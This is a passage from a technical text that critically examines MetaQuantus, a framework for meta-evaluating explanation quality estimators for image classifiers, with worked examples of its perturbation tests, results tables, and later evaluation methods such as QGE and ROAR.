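The explanation method stays the same throughout, but it computes a new map for every changed image or network. Two photographs that look identical can have very different gradient maps, and one map may be better than the other. An estimator that correctly scored the two maps differently would look unreliable, so an unstable explanation method can lower a good estimator's result.

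### Minor and disruptive perturbations

Let $\hat{y}$ be the original prediction, $y'$ the prediction after the change, and $\epsilon$ a number much smaller than 1. Hedström and colleagues define two kinds of change, or perturbation:

- A perturbation is minor if $\lVert \hat{y} - y' \rVert \leq \epsilon$. For a classifier, this means that the predicted class stays the same.
- A perturbation is disruptive if $\lVert \hat{y} - y' \rVert > \epsilon$, which means that the predicted class changes.

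MetaQuantus tests whether a quality estimator has two properties. Noise resilience (NR) means that its scores hardly change after a minor perturbation, and adversary reactivity (AR) means that they change substantially after a disruptive one. "Adversary" here refers to stronger noise, not an attacker. An estimator needs both properties, because one that always returned the same number would be perfectly resilient, and one whose scores jumped at every minor change would be very reactive. The package's PyPI page compares the procedure to the vulnerability and penetration tests run on software before release.

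The definitions depend only on whether the predicted class changes, not on the size of the perturbation. The imperceptible alteration that made a network classify a panda as a "busby" counts as disruptive. Replacing the snow behind a husky with grass counts as minor if the network still predicts the same class, even if it now does so for a different reason and an accurate map would have to change. Hedström and colleagues accept that someone could exploit the definitions by searching for the strongest minor perturbation or the weakest disruptive one, but see no practical point in doing so. An image close to the boundary between two classes can cause the same problem without such a search.

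The definitions extend easily to networks that assign several labels to one image, since the tester can compare the whole list of yes-or-no predictions. Extending them to networks that predict a quantity, such as a patient's age from an X-ray, is harder because someone would have to decide how many years a prediction must shift to count as disruptive. Hedström and colleagues leave this to future work.

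### The two perturbation tests

The Input Perturbation Test adds independent random noise to every pixel:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{U}(\alpha, \beta)$$

The paper's example settings draw the noise uniformly from −0.001 to 0.001 for a minor perturbation and from 0 to 1 for a disruptive one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the disruptive noise raises them by 0.5 on average, so the image becomes brighter as well as speckled.

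The Model Perturbation Test leaves the image alone and multiplies every weight $\theta$ of the network by its own random factor:

$$\theta' = \theta \cdot \nu, \qquad \nu \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \Sigma)$$

Here the example settings are $\Sigma = 0.001$ for a minor perturbation and $\Sigma = 2.0$ for a disruptive one. If $\Sigma$ is a standard deviation, the disruptive setting reverses the sign of about 31 per cent of the weights.

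This is milder than the weight randomisation in MPRT, because multiplying a weight by a factor that averages 1 preserves its value on average. If the weights of a layer average zero, the disrupted weights still correlate with the trained ones at $1/\sqrt{1 + 2^2}$, or about 0.45. The disrupted network may therefore retain some of what the original learned, even if it predicts a different class.

The right amount of noise depends on the network and the data. For a ResNet-18 and ImageNet photographs, Hedström (2024), in *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024*, kept the same settings for minor perturbations but changed those for disruptive perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.5 for the weights and an input noise of 3.0. At that weight setting, only about 2 per cent of the weights change sign, and the correlation with the trained weights is about 0.89. Small errors can build up over many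 layers, so this may still change most predictions. But two testers who follow the definition may disrupt their networks to very different degrees.

### The four measures

The tester applies the estimator to the maps that $L$ explanation methods produce for $N$ images, first without perturbation and then after each of $K$ random perturbations of the same kind. The tester then compares the scores before and after perturbation using two measures, each with one version for minor perturbations and one for disruptive ones.

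Intra-consistency (IAC) asks whether the scores of one explanation method have shifted. Let $\hat{q}$ be the list of its original scores on the $N$ images and $q'_k$ the list after perturbation $k$. Then

$$\mathrm{IAC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\hat{q},\ q'_k)$$

where $p$ is the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference between the two scores of each image, ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the increases with the ranks of the decreases. A high p-value means that increases and decreases roughly balance, and a low one that the scores have mostly moved in one direction. Hedström and colleagues chose this test because an estimator's raw scores often have little meaning in themselves, and the test makes only weak assumptions about how they are distributed.

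A high p-value is good after minor perturbations, but a low one is good after disruptive perturbations, so the tester uses $1 - \mathrm{IAC}$ for the disruptive case to make higher scores better in both. The formula as printed covers a single explanation method, but one can average the results over several methods.

Inter-consistency (IEC) compares individual scores. The tester averages the perturbed scores over the $K$ perturbations and then calculates

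$$\mathrm{IEC} = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L} U_{ij}$$

where $U_{ij}$ is 1 if the score of method $j$ on image $i$ behaves as it should, and 0 otherwise. After minor perturbations, $U_{ij}$ is 1 if method $j$ has the same rank among the $L$ methods as before. After disruptive perturbations, it is 1 if the score has become worse:

$$\bar{Q}^{D}_{ij} < \bar{Q}_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ contains the original scores and $\bar{Q}^D$ the averages after disruption. The inequality is reversed for estimators where a low score is good.

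Hedström and colleagues compare scores after a disruption rather than require the ranking of the methods to change, because a disruption could lower the scores of all methods equally and leave the ranking as it was. They could not exclude this possibility because how explanation methods respond to a disruption is unverifiable. They say that comparing scores avoids the problem by staying within the verifiable spaces, but by their own classification the scores belong to the unverifiable spaces. The tester can verify that the prediction changed, but not that the quality of the map fell.

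The meta-consistency (MC) score is the mean of the four measures:

$$\mathrm{MC} = \frac{1}{4}\big(\mathrm{IAC}_{NR} + \mathrm{IAC}_{AR} + \mathrm{IEC}_{NR} + \mathrm{IEC}_{AR}\big)$$

The MC score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Each of the two perturbation tests gives its own score, and Hedström and colleagues also report the average of the two.

### From raw scores to MC

Suppose a tester is assessing an estimator for which a high score is good. The tester uses five images, three explanation methods (A, B and C), one minor perturbation and one disruptive perturbation, so $K = 1$. The table shows invented scores before any perturbation and after each kind.

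| Image | A | A, minor | A, disruptive | B | B, minor | B, disruptive | C | C, minor | C, disruptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
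| 5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

After the minor perturbation, the scores of method A change by 0.01, −0.02, 0.03, −0.04 and 0.05. Ranked by size, these changes get the ranks 1 to 5. The ranks of the increases add up to $1 + 3 + 5 = 9$ and those of the decreases to $2 + 4 = 6$. If every change were equally likely to be an increase or a decrease, there would be 32 equally likely patterns of signs. In 26 of them, the two sums would be at least as unequal as 9 and 6, so the p-value is $26/32 = 0.8125$. The same calculation for the other columns gives:

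| Method | p-value, minor | p-value, disruptive | Images with a lower score after disruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8125 | 0.0625 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.125 | 4 of 5 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.8125 | 2 of 5 |

The intra-consistency for noise resilience is the mean of the first column of p-values, 0.646. For adversary reactivity, it is 1 minus the mean of the second column, or 1 − 0.333 = 0.667.

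For the rankings, the tester compares the three methods on each image. On images 1, 2 and 5, the minor perturbation leaves all three ranks unchanged. On image 3, method C overtakes method B, so only A keeps its rank. On image 4, the order changes from A, C, B to B, A, C, so no method keeps its rank. In total, 10 of the 15 ranks are unchanged, which gives an inter-consistency of 0.667. Method B has the highest possible p-value even though its rise on image 4 changed every rank there, so the two measures record different things.

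After the disruption, 11 of the 15 scores are lower than before, which gives 0.733. The MC score is therefore

$$\frac{0.646 + 0.667 + 0.667 + 0.733}{4} = 0.678$$

### Whether disruption should lower the score

In the example, most of the points the estimator loses for reactivity come from method C, whose scores rose on three images after the disruption. This is a fault in the estimator only if C's maps did not really improve. If they did, the higher scores were correct. An otherwise identical estimator that wrongly gave C lower scores on all five images would have an MC score of 0.79.

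Hedström and colleagues define faithfulness as how closely an explanation follows the model's predictive behaviour. After a disruption, the explanation method produces a new explanation for the disrupted model. By this definition, the new explanation can be as faithful to the disrupted model as the original explanation was to the original model.

This happens with a linear classifier. Take the weights (4, 3, −2, −1) and the image (0, 1, 0.5, 1) again, and a classifier that predicts "cat" if the score is positive. The score is 1, so the prediction is "cat". If the random factors change the weights to (4, −3, −4, −1), the score becomes −6 and the prediction changes, so the perturbation is disruptive. The input × gradient map changes from (0, 3, −1, −1) to (0, −3, −2, −1). In both maps, each value equals the drop in the score when that pixel turns black. With black replacements, the map's faithfulness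 correlation is therefore 1 before and after the disruption, which is correct.

The same holds for other images and other weights. If a tester used only this method, all the scores would stay at 1 after the disruption, so the estimator would get zero on both measures of reactivity. An estimator that returned 1 regardless of the map would get the same result.

In MetaQuantus, the map after the disruption still explains the class that the network predicted originally. A map can explain a low class score as accurately as a high one, so it doesn't deserve a lower quality score just because the network no longer predicts that class. The second map in the example correctly shows that three pixels count against "cat".

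Hedström and colleagues justify the expected drop with an idealised case. It has four steps:

1. An ideal estimator returns the true quality of an explanation method.
2. This true quality varies only slightly, so the original score is already about as high as the method can get.
3. After a disruption, every score should differ from the original one.
4. A score that differs from the maximum can only be lower.

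The third step is circular, because an ideal estimator would return a different score only if the true quality had changed. The second step is also doubtful, since a disruption can improve a map. For the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, input × gradient wrongly gives the input a score of 0 at $x = 2$, where the function is flat. Suppose the network predicts the class only if the output is above 0.75, and noise moves the input to 0.5. The output falls from 1 to 0.5, so the prediction changes. But the gradient is now 1, so input × gradient gives a score of 0.5, which is exactly what the input contributed.

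Hedström and colleagues partly concede this. They write that quality estimates vary more in practice than in the idealised case, that the inequality might not always hold, and that they don't expect the inter-consistency for reactivity to come close to 1. They add that a claim about any specific estimator would need its own proof. A low inter-consistency for reactivity can therefore mean either that the estimator is unresponsive or that the explanations did not get worse.

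Explanations of disrupted networks may often be worse in practice. The infidelity results of Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest this for Inception but not for BERT. Whether the premise holds may depend on the network and the explanation method, and a tester can't check this with the estimator being tested.

An estimator can also react to a disruption for reasons unrelated to the map. Suppose that pixel-flipping lowers the probability of the original class from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0. After a disruption, the network no longer predicts this class, and the probability starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.03, 0.01 and 0. The average drop, where high is good, goes from 0.55 to 0.03, so the estimator appears to react correctly. The area under the curve, where low is good, goes from 0.95 to 0.07, so the explanation appears to have improved according to the same estimator. Both changes come mainly from the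 lower starting probability, which would have affected the scores of almost any map.

The premise is easier to defend for some other properties, such as localisation. A localisation score should fall if heavy noise scatters the map over the whole image, whatever the network does with the object. For complexity estimators, scores would drop only if disrupted networks produced less concise maps. This is the assumption behind Efficient MPRT, and it has the same weaknesses here.

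For faithfulness, a tester could avoid the objection by keeping the original map and scoring it against the disrupted network. In the linear example, the original map (0, 3, −1, −1) no longer matches the actual drops of (0, −3, −2, −1), and its faithfulness correlation falls from 1 to −0.61. A valid estimator's score has to change, because the map describes the network before it was disrupted. This test works best if the original map was accurate, since an inaccurate one might happen to fit the disrupted network better.

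## What MetaQuantus found and what its score can show

Hedström and colleagues applied MetaQuantus to ten quality estimators, two from each of five families. They used ImageNet, MNIST, Fashion MNIST and a customised MNIST with digits placed on small colour photographs. Each test used five perturbations of each kind ($K = 5$), and they ran everything three times. They compared three explanation methods on 206 ImageNet photographs and six methods on the other three datasets, which had between 384 and 1,024 test images each. The table gives the meta-consistency (MC) score, averaged over the input test and the weight test.

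| Family | Estimator | ImageNet | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | Customised MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity | Sparseness | 0.636 | 0.558 | 0.536 | 0.616 |
| Complexity | Complexity | 0.562 | 0.521 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.540 | 0.530 | 0.562 |
| Faithfulness | Pixel-flipping | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| Localisation | Pointing-Game | 0.537 | 0.586 | 0.583 | 0.687 |
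| Localisation | Relevance mass accuracy | 0.580 | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.621 |
| Randomisation | Random logit | 0.604 | 0.666 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Randomisation | MPRT | 0.697 | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.657 |
| Robustness | Max-sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.649 | 0.639 | 0.637 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.615 | 0.741 | 0.710 | 0.697 |

(The published average for pixel-flipping on Fashion MNIST is 0.530, but its scores in the two tests, 0.573 and 0.649, average 0.611.)

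Sparseness measures how unequal a map's scores are, and the complexity estimator is the entropy of the pixels' shares of the total score. Pointing-Game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object, and relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score inside the box. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the map relative to a small change in the image.

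No estimator scored close to 1, and none was best on every dataset. On ImageNet, pixel-flipping and MPRT were nearly tied. Pixel-flipping's score had a standard deviation of 0.095, so even its lead over sparseness is uncertain.

### Boxes, rankings and settings

Hedström and colleagues found that the localisation estimators reacted poorly to disruption, and they suspect that overly large bounding boxes are the cause. On MNIST, the box covers about 35 per cent of the picture, and sometimes up to 64 per cent, so even a randomly scattered map puts a good part of its attribution inside the box. On customised MNIST, where the box covers 25 per cent, Pointing-Game scored 0.873 in the input test, compared with 0.672 on ordinary MNIST.

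But box size can't explain the results of the weight test. On customised MNIST, with the same small boxes, Pointing-Game scored only 0.502 on that test. Sparseness doesn't use a box, yet disrupting the weights made only 8.4 per cent of its scores worse on ordinary MNIST and 8.3 per cent on Fashion MNIST.

Both figures are close to one twelfth, as we would expect if five of the six explanation methods had produced the same maps as before and the sixth had scored worse half the time. One of the six, GradientSHAP, samples points at random, so its maps vary from run to run even when nothing else changes. The disrupted weights may therefore never have affected most of the maps, perhaps because of a software fault. We can't confirm this from the published figures, and Hedström and colleagues don't mention the possibility. If this is right, no estimator that uses only the map could have responded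 to the disruption in this test.

The faithfulness estimators, especially faithfulness correlation, often ranked the explanation methods differently after minor perturbations. Hedström and colleagues suggest that this comes from the estimators' known sensitivity to their settings.

If an estimator ranked three methods at random, each method would keep its rank a third of the time. On ImageNet, which had three methods, faithfulness correlation kept methods at the same rank with a frequency of 0.342 in the input test and 0.329 in the weight test. Its ranking for a single photograph was therefore no more repeatable than a random one. On the other datasets, which had six methods, chance was 0.167 and faithfulness correlation scored between 0.18 and 0.20. Pixel-flipping was clearly above chance, at about 0.71 on ImageNet and 0.30 on MNIST.

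Some of this instability may come from the random sets of pixels that faithfulness correlation draws, not from the perturbations. A tester could measure that part by repeating the estimate without any perturbation, and reduce it by drawing more sets.

Hedström and colleagues also used the MC score to choose settings for faithfulness correlation on ImageNet. They tried three replacement colours and four set sizes, and the best of the 12 combinations replaced 102 pixels at a time with the average colour. They note that the 12 scores differed little, although earlier studies had found that such settings strongly affect which explanation method ranks first. Both findings can hold, because two settings can be equally consistent and still rank different methods first. The scores give only weak support for the recommended setting, because one of the 12 combinations would probably score slightly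 higher than the rest even if all were equally good.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes faithfulness estimators in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare, how to assess the network's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. An MC score shows how consistently an estimator built from one set of choices behaves, but it is not evidence that the estimator answers a developer's question.

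To test whether the results depend on the type of network, Hedström and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with two vision transformers. The four localisation estimators they tested had similar strengths and weaknesses on all three networks, and Pointing-Game was always weak. Sparseness always did better than the complexity estimator. They conclude that the framework works regardless of architecture, but the experiments support this only for estimators computed from the map alone or from the map and the box. Faithfulness and randomisation estimators also query or alter the network, so its architecture could matter more for them.

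The MetaQuantus paper also reports that estimators from the same family have more similar results on its four measures than estimators from different families. Tomsett and colleagues and Gevaert and colleagues had found only weak correlations within a family, but they correlated the scores that estimators gave to explanations. Two estimators can be equally stable and equally reactive while giving every explanation different scores. A rank correlation over four numbers is also very imprecise, since two random orderings match exactly one time in 24.

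### Two useless estimators

To check the framework itself, Hedström and colleagues constructed two estimators that ignore the network, the image and the map. One returns the same set of scores every time. The other draws new scores at random, from a much higher range after a perturbation than before it. In the input test they got the following results:

| Estimator | IAC, minor | IAC, disruptive | IEC, minor | IEC, disruptive |
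| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.015 | 0.983 | 0.248 | 0.000 |

Intra-consistency (IAC) is based on p-values. Inter-consistency (IEC) is based on ranks after minor perturbations and on falling quality after disruptive ones. The weight test gave almost the same numbers. Hedström and colleagues conclude that the framework passed, because each useless estimator failed at least one of the two requirements, noise resilience and adversary reactivity.

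That is true of the four separate measures, but the MC score averages them. The MetaQuantus paper doesn't work out this average for its two controls. For the constant estimator it is

$$\frac{1 + 0 + 1 + 0}{4} = 0.5$$

which is more than the 0.480 that faithfulness correlation got on ImageNet. The difference is well within the error. Still, an estimator that never looks at the explanation did at least as well as one that researchers use to choose between explanation methods.

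In the weight test on MNIST, Pointing-Game's four measures were 1, 0, 1 and 0, the same as the constant estimator's. Its scores almost never changed under either minor or disruptive perturbations. The complexity estimator also scored exactly 0.5 in this test, and sparseness and relevance mass accuracy scored slightly less. Four of the ten estimators therefore did no better than a constant, although the maps themselves may be the cause.

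The random estimator's MC score is about 0.31. It would have been higher if the estimator's scores had fallen after a perturbation instead of rising, even with nothing else changed. With an IEC of 1 for disruption, the MC score would be 0.56.

A third useless estimator does far better than either control. Suppose an estimator ignores the map and returns the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. A disruptive perturbation changes the predicted class, so this probability will almost always fall, and both measures of reactivity will be close to 1. All the explanation methods receive the same score on every image, so their ranks never change, and the IEC for minor perturbations is 1. Even if its IAC for minor perturbations were 0, its MC score would be

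$$\frac{0 + 1 + 1 + 1}{4} = 0.75$$

The highest average in the whole benchmark was 0.741. A high MC score can thus come entirely from the network's prediction.

This affects how we should read pixel-flipping's success, because its score also depends on the probability of the original class. Hedström and colleagues measure it by the area under the curve, where lower is better. The area usually shrinks after a disruption, so the score seems to improve. Its IEC for disruption should therefore be low, but in the weight test on ImageNet it was 0.863. Perhaps the area grew for most images, or perhaps the comparison was not reversed for this estimator, as it should be when low values are good. If it was not reversed, the figure counts explanations that scored better under pixel-flipping after the disruption, and once corrected, the estimator's average MC score would drop from 0.698 to about 0.59.

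### What the p-values can reach

A good estimator may still vary a little for harmless reasons, such as random sampling. Suppose that after a minor perturbation some of its scores rise slightly and others fall, with no tendency in either direction. The Wilcoxon test then has nothing to detect, and all p-values between 0 and 1 are about equally likely. Their average is

$$\int_0^1 p\, dp = 0.5$$

The IAC for noise resilience will therefore be about 0.5, even though the estimator is working correctly. If its other three scores were perfect, its MC score would be $(0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875$. An estimator with any random variation can't be expected to reach 1, the score Hedström and colleagues describe as optimal.

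The ImageNet results look very much like this. Of the 20 IAC values for minor perturbations (ten estimators in two tests), 15 lie between 0.45 and 0.59. These values mostly show that the scores didn't shift systematically, and they hardly distinguish one estimator from another. Pointing-Game has the highest values, 0.685 and 0.868, probably because it can only return 0 or 1. Small changes in a map usually leave its score unchanged, and when no score changes, the p-value is 1, which raises a coarse estimator's IAC regardless of what it measures.

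The same reasoning gives a baseline for an estimator whose scores are pure noise from a distribution that never changes. Both IAC values are about 0.5. With $L$ explanation methods, the IEC is $1/L$ for minor perturbations and one half for disruptive ones, so the expected MC score is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(0.5 + 0.5 + \frac{1}{L} + 0.5\right)$$

This is 0.458 for three methods and 0.417 for six. The next table compares it with faithfulness correlation on ImageNet.

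| | IAC, minor | IAC, disruptive | IEC, minor | IEC, disruptive | MC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure noise, three methods | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.458 |
| Faithfulness correlation, input test | 0.518 | 0.550 | 0.342 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Faithfulness correlation, weight test | 0.497 | 0.586 | 0.329 | 0.546 | 0.490 |

All four measures are close to the values pure noise would give. On this dataset and with these settings, MetaQuantus found almost no sign that faithfulness correlation responded to anything. On MNIST, faithfulness correlation did respond, with an IAC of about 0.9 for disruption, but its rankings were still close to random.

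The number of images also matters, because a p-value measures how strong the evidence for a shift is, and more images provide more evidence. Suppose a perturbation shifts the scores by a tenth of the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the changes follow a normal distribution, typical p-values are:

| Number of images | Typical p-value |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.49 |
| 206 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 0.002 |

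Going from 50 images to 1,024 lowers the MC score by about 0.12 if this shift follows a minor perturbation and raises it by the same amount if it follows a disruption, even though the estimator hasn't changed. This may partly explain why many estimators had a higher IAC for disruption on MNIST, where there were 1,024 images, than on ImageNet, where Hedström and colleagues processed 206 photographs in batches of 50. The networks and pictures also differ, so the tables can't separate these causes.

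P-values depend on the number of images, so scores based on them are comparable only between estimators tested on the same number. Measuring the size of the shift instead, for example as the average change divided by its standard deviation, would avoid this dependence. The four measures should also appear next to the MC score, along with the results of a constant estimator and a random one.

### Whether randomisation tests have an advantage

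The randomisation and robustness families had the highest MC scores overall. Hedström and colleagues suggest that this may be because the estimators in these families already involve randomness. MPRT, for example, randomises the network's weights, and max-sensitivity adds noise to the image. MetaQuantus perturbs the same things, so it might give higher scores to estimators that work as it does.

If perturbing the weights favoured MPRT, we would expect it to do best in the weight test. It did better in the input test on all four datasets:

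| Dataset | MPRT, input test | MPRT, weight test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.762 | 0.631 |
| MNIST | 0.624 | 0.542 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.622 | 0.518 |
| Customised MNIST | 0.673 | 0.641 |

Six other estimators also scored higher in the input test on every dataset, so MPRT is not the only one with this gap. The random logit test, which doesn't change the weights, beat MPRT on three of the four datasets. Among the robustness estimators, max-sensitivity always did better in the input test, but the local Lipschitz estimate did better in the weight test on three datasets. These results show little sign of a direct advantage. Random sampling within an estimator should, if anything, make its rankings less stable.

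MPRT and MetaQuantus also both rely on the assumption that damaging a network should change what they measure, which is the explanation for MPRT and the explanation's quality score for MetaQuantus. On a task where an accurate map should stay much the same despite the damage, both could give misleading results.

This matters for the two revised tests because the evidence that they are more reliable than MPRT comes from MetaQuantus. In "A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", Hedström and colleagues compared the three tests on four combinations of network and dataset, each with four sets of explanation methods. Efficient MPRT (eMPRT), which measures the rise in complexity, had the highest MC score in nine of these 16 settings. Smooth MPRT (sMPRT), which averages out noise first, had the highest score in seven.

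The original test was never the best, but it beat one of the two new tests in eight settings. It beat sMPRT in all four settings that used only absolute gradients, the $z^+$ rule and input × gradient. It beat eMPRT in four settings that used larger sets of methods, all of which included guided backpropagation and GradCAM.

Most of the differences are small:

| Test | Average MC, all 16 settings | Average MC, eight ImageNet settings |
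| --- | --- | --- |
| MPRT | 0.611 | 0.623 |
| sMPRT | 0.624 | 0.635 |
| eMPRT | 0.647 | 0.625 |

The winner led the original by more than the larger of their two standard deviations in only five settings, four on MNIST and one on Fashion MNIST. None were on ImageNet, where the averages for eMPRT and the original are almost identical. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that not all the differences are statistically significant. Their claim of improved reliability has reasonable support for eMPRT on MNIST but very little for photographs.

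The choice of explanation methods often affected the MC score more than the choice of test did. On MNIST, eMPRT scored 0.740 with one set of methods and 0.618 with another. Hedström and colleagues had concluded from the original MetaQuantus experiments that the choice of methods has limited influence on the MC score, but here it could easily change which test scored highest.

Even a perfectly reliable eMPRT would measure only a rise in complexity, not whether the explanation changed.

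### Later estimators

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) addresses the problem that a raw quality score means little by itself. A pixel-flipping score may be good because the map is good, or because the network's output on this image drops sharply no matter which pixels the tester removes. Researchers often compare the score with that of a random map, but a single random map may be unusually good or bad by chance.

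Their alternative is to compare the map with its inverse. The inverse map $\hat{e}^{\,\mathrm{inv}}$ contains the same values in the opposite order, so the pixel with the highest score gets the lowest, the second highest gets the second lowest, and so on. The Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is the difference between the two quality scores:

$$\mathrm{QGE}(\hat{e}) = \Psi(\hat{e}) - \Psi(\hat{e}^{\,\mathrm{inv}})$$

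In the earlier example with a linear classifier and drops of 10, 3, 2 and 1, map A had an average drop of 10.8 in pixel-flipping. Its inverse removes the pixels in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, giving cumulative drops in the class score of 1, 3, 6 and 16. The average is $26/5 = 5.2$, so the QGE is 5.6. Map B has an average drop of 10 and its inverse averages 6, giving a QGE of 4, so map A still scores higher. If removing any pixel had destroyed the prediction completely, both maps would have had a QGE of zero.

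Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested this on two small tabular datasets, where they could evaluate every possible ranking of the features. One had ten features and therefore 3,628,800 rankings, and the other had nine and 362,880. For the first dataset, QGE put 85 per cent of all pairs of explanations in the same order as the original pixel-flipping score. The usual comparison with random maps needed more than six maps to do as well, whereas QGE needs only one extra evaluation.

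They also confirmed that QGE values are centred on zero, so that a positive value should indicate an above-average explanation. The centring follows from the definition, because inverting a map twice restores the original order:

$$\mathrm{QGE}(\hat{e}^{\,\mathrm{inv}}) = -\mathrm{QGE}(\hat{e})$$

Every positive value therefore has a negative counterpart, but the sign can still be wrong for a particular map. For example, a map that scores 0.6 where the average is 0.4 is better than average, but if its inverse scores 0.7, its QGE is −0.1. The 15 per cent of pairs that changed order show that the estimate loses some information about the original scores.

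Eiras-Franco and colleagues report that QGE also makes existing estimators statistically more reliable. It would expose the useless estimator that returns the network's class probability, because that probability is the same for a map and its inverse, so the difference is always zero. The difference is also always zero for sparseness and entropy, which depend on the values in a map and not on their positions, so QGE can't help with them. Nor can subtracting two scores correct an estimator that measures the wrong property.

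Pixel-flipping may have this problem, because the altered images are unlike the training data. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) examines the best-known remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester removes the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset, retrains the network on what is left and measures how much accuracy it loses. Because the network has now been trained on altered images, their difference from the original data should no longer matter. Surprisingly, many popular explanation methods had scored no better than random ones under ROAR.

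Cai and colleagues trace much of this to the sign of the scores. A feature that two classes share may count against the class being explained and so have a strongly negative score. ROAR leaves that feature in the image, and the retrained network can use it to recognise the object. Accuracy then stays high, and the explanation looks poor even if all its scores were correct. In their example with integrated gradients, they instead kept the highest-scoring tenth of the features and removed the rest, and the retrained network's accuracy was more than 20 per cent higher than under ROAR.

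Their analysis is relevant to MetaQuantus but doesn't criticise it. The sign problem makes ROAR wrong in much the same way each time, and strange images may cause a similarly consistent error in pixel-flipping. An estimator with such an error can rank the methods identically after every minor perturbation. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that people may misread the results of their tests.

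In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) have since proposed Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, a criterion centred on how well an explanation aligns with its model. They call existing approaches fragmented and difficult to calibrate. They applied the criterion to images, text and tables, and to kinds of explanation that MetaQuantus did not cover, including sparse autoencoders and explanations written by language models.

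A correct estimator of alignment could still get a low MetaQuantus score, because a map can stay just as accurate after a disruption, as in the linear example.

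## Testing estimators where the answer is known

A tester can build a case where they already know the right explanation, instead of predicting how a score should change after a disruption. A good estimator should score the right explanation above wrong ones. This avoids the Challenge of Unverifiability, but only for that case.

Researchers build cases with a known answer in three ways. Some plant a feature in the training images and confirm that the network relies on it. Others use a model that a person can read, such as a decision tree or a fixed formula. Still others remove one part of an image at a time and record how the network's output changes. Most of these experiments test explanation methods against the known answer, and only a few test the quality estimators.

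### A linear rule and two random maps

The rule $f(x) = 8x_1 + 3x_2 + 5x_3 - x_4$ gives an image with pixel values (0.5, 1, 0, 1) a score of 6, to which the pixels contribute exactly (4, 3, 0, −1). As with the earlier linear classifiers, the map of these exact contributions has a faithfulness correlation of 1 when black replaces the pixels.

For a rule that adds up separate contributions, faithfulness correlation over all sets of a given size equals the ordinary correlation between the map and the contributions. This makes other maps easy to score:

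| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Faithfulness correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact contributions | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Weights | 8 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 0.72 |
| Random map | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Another random map | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |

The estimator passes because it ranks the exact contributions first, but one random map scored 0.92 by chance. Randomly shuffling a map's values over $d$ pixels gives scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d-1}$, which is 0.58 for four pixels and 0.1 for 101. A test on a model with few input pixels therefore needs many random maps.

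The weights scored worse than the lucky map, even though they describe the rule's sensitivities perfectly. A tester who had treated the weights as the right answer would have blamed the estimator for a score of 0.72. Some published experiments have this problem.

### Boxes and letters

Hedström and colleagues object that a trained network may not use the features someone planted in its data. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, address this by checking each network before they test any saliency maps. Their images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels that may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, all white and randomly placed, which gives 12 combinations of objects. They trained a network on images labelled by a chosen rule, then confirmed that it was almost always right on new images of every combination the rule covered. Because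 some combinations differ in only one object, this accuracy shows which objects affect the prediction.

Two of the seven rules depend on a single object, for instance "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five involve several objects. Under one of them, the answer depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

A method succeeded on a combination if more than half of its map's total score fell on the relevant objects. With the single-object rules, most methods met this threshold on average, but gradient maps, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. The only method that succeeded on every combination containing both relevant and irrelevant objects was one version of DeepLIFT. With the other five rules, only LRP-ε did so, and for just one rule. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object whatever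 the rule, so a user could not have worked out which rule the network followed.

Kim and colleagues note that gradient maps and GradCAM had passed the randomisation tests of 2018. In their study, gradient maps did badly even on the easiest rules, which is good evidence that passing those tests is a poor indicator of whether a map points to the right object.

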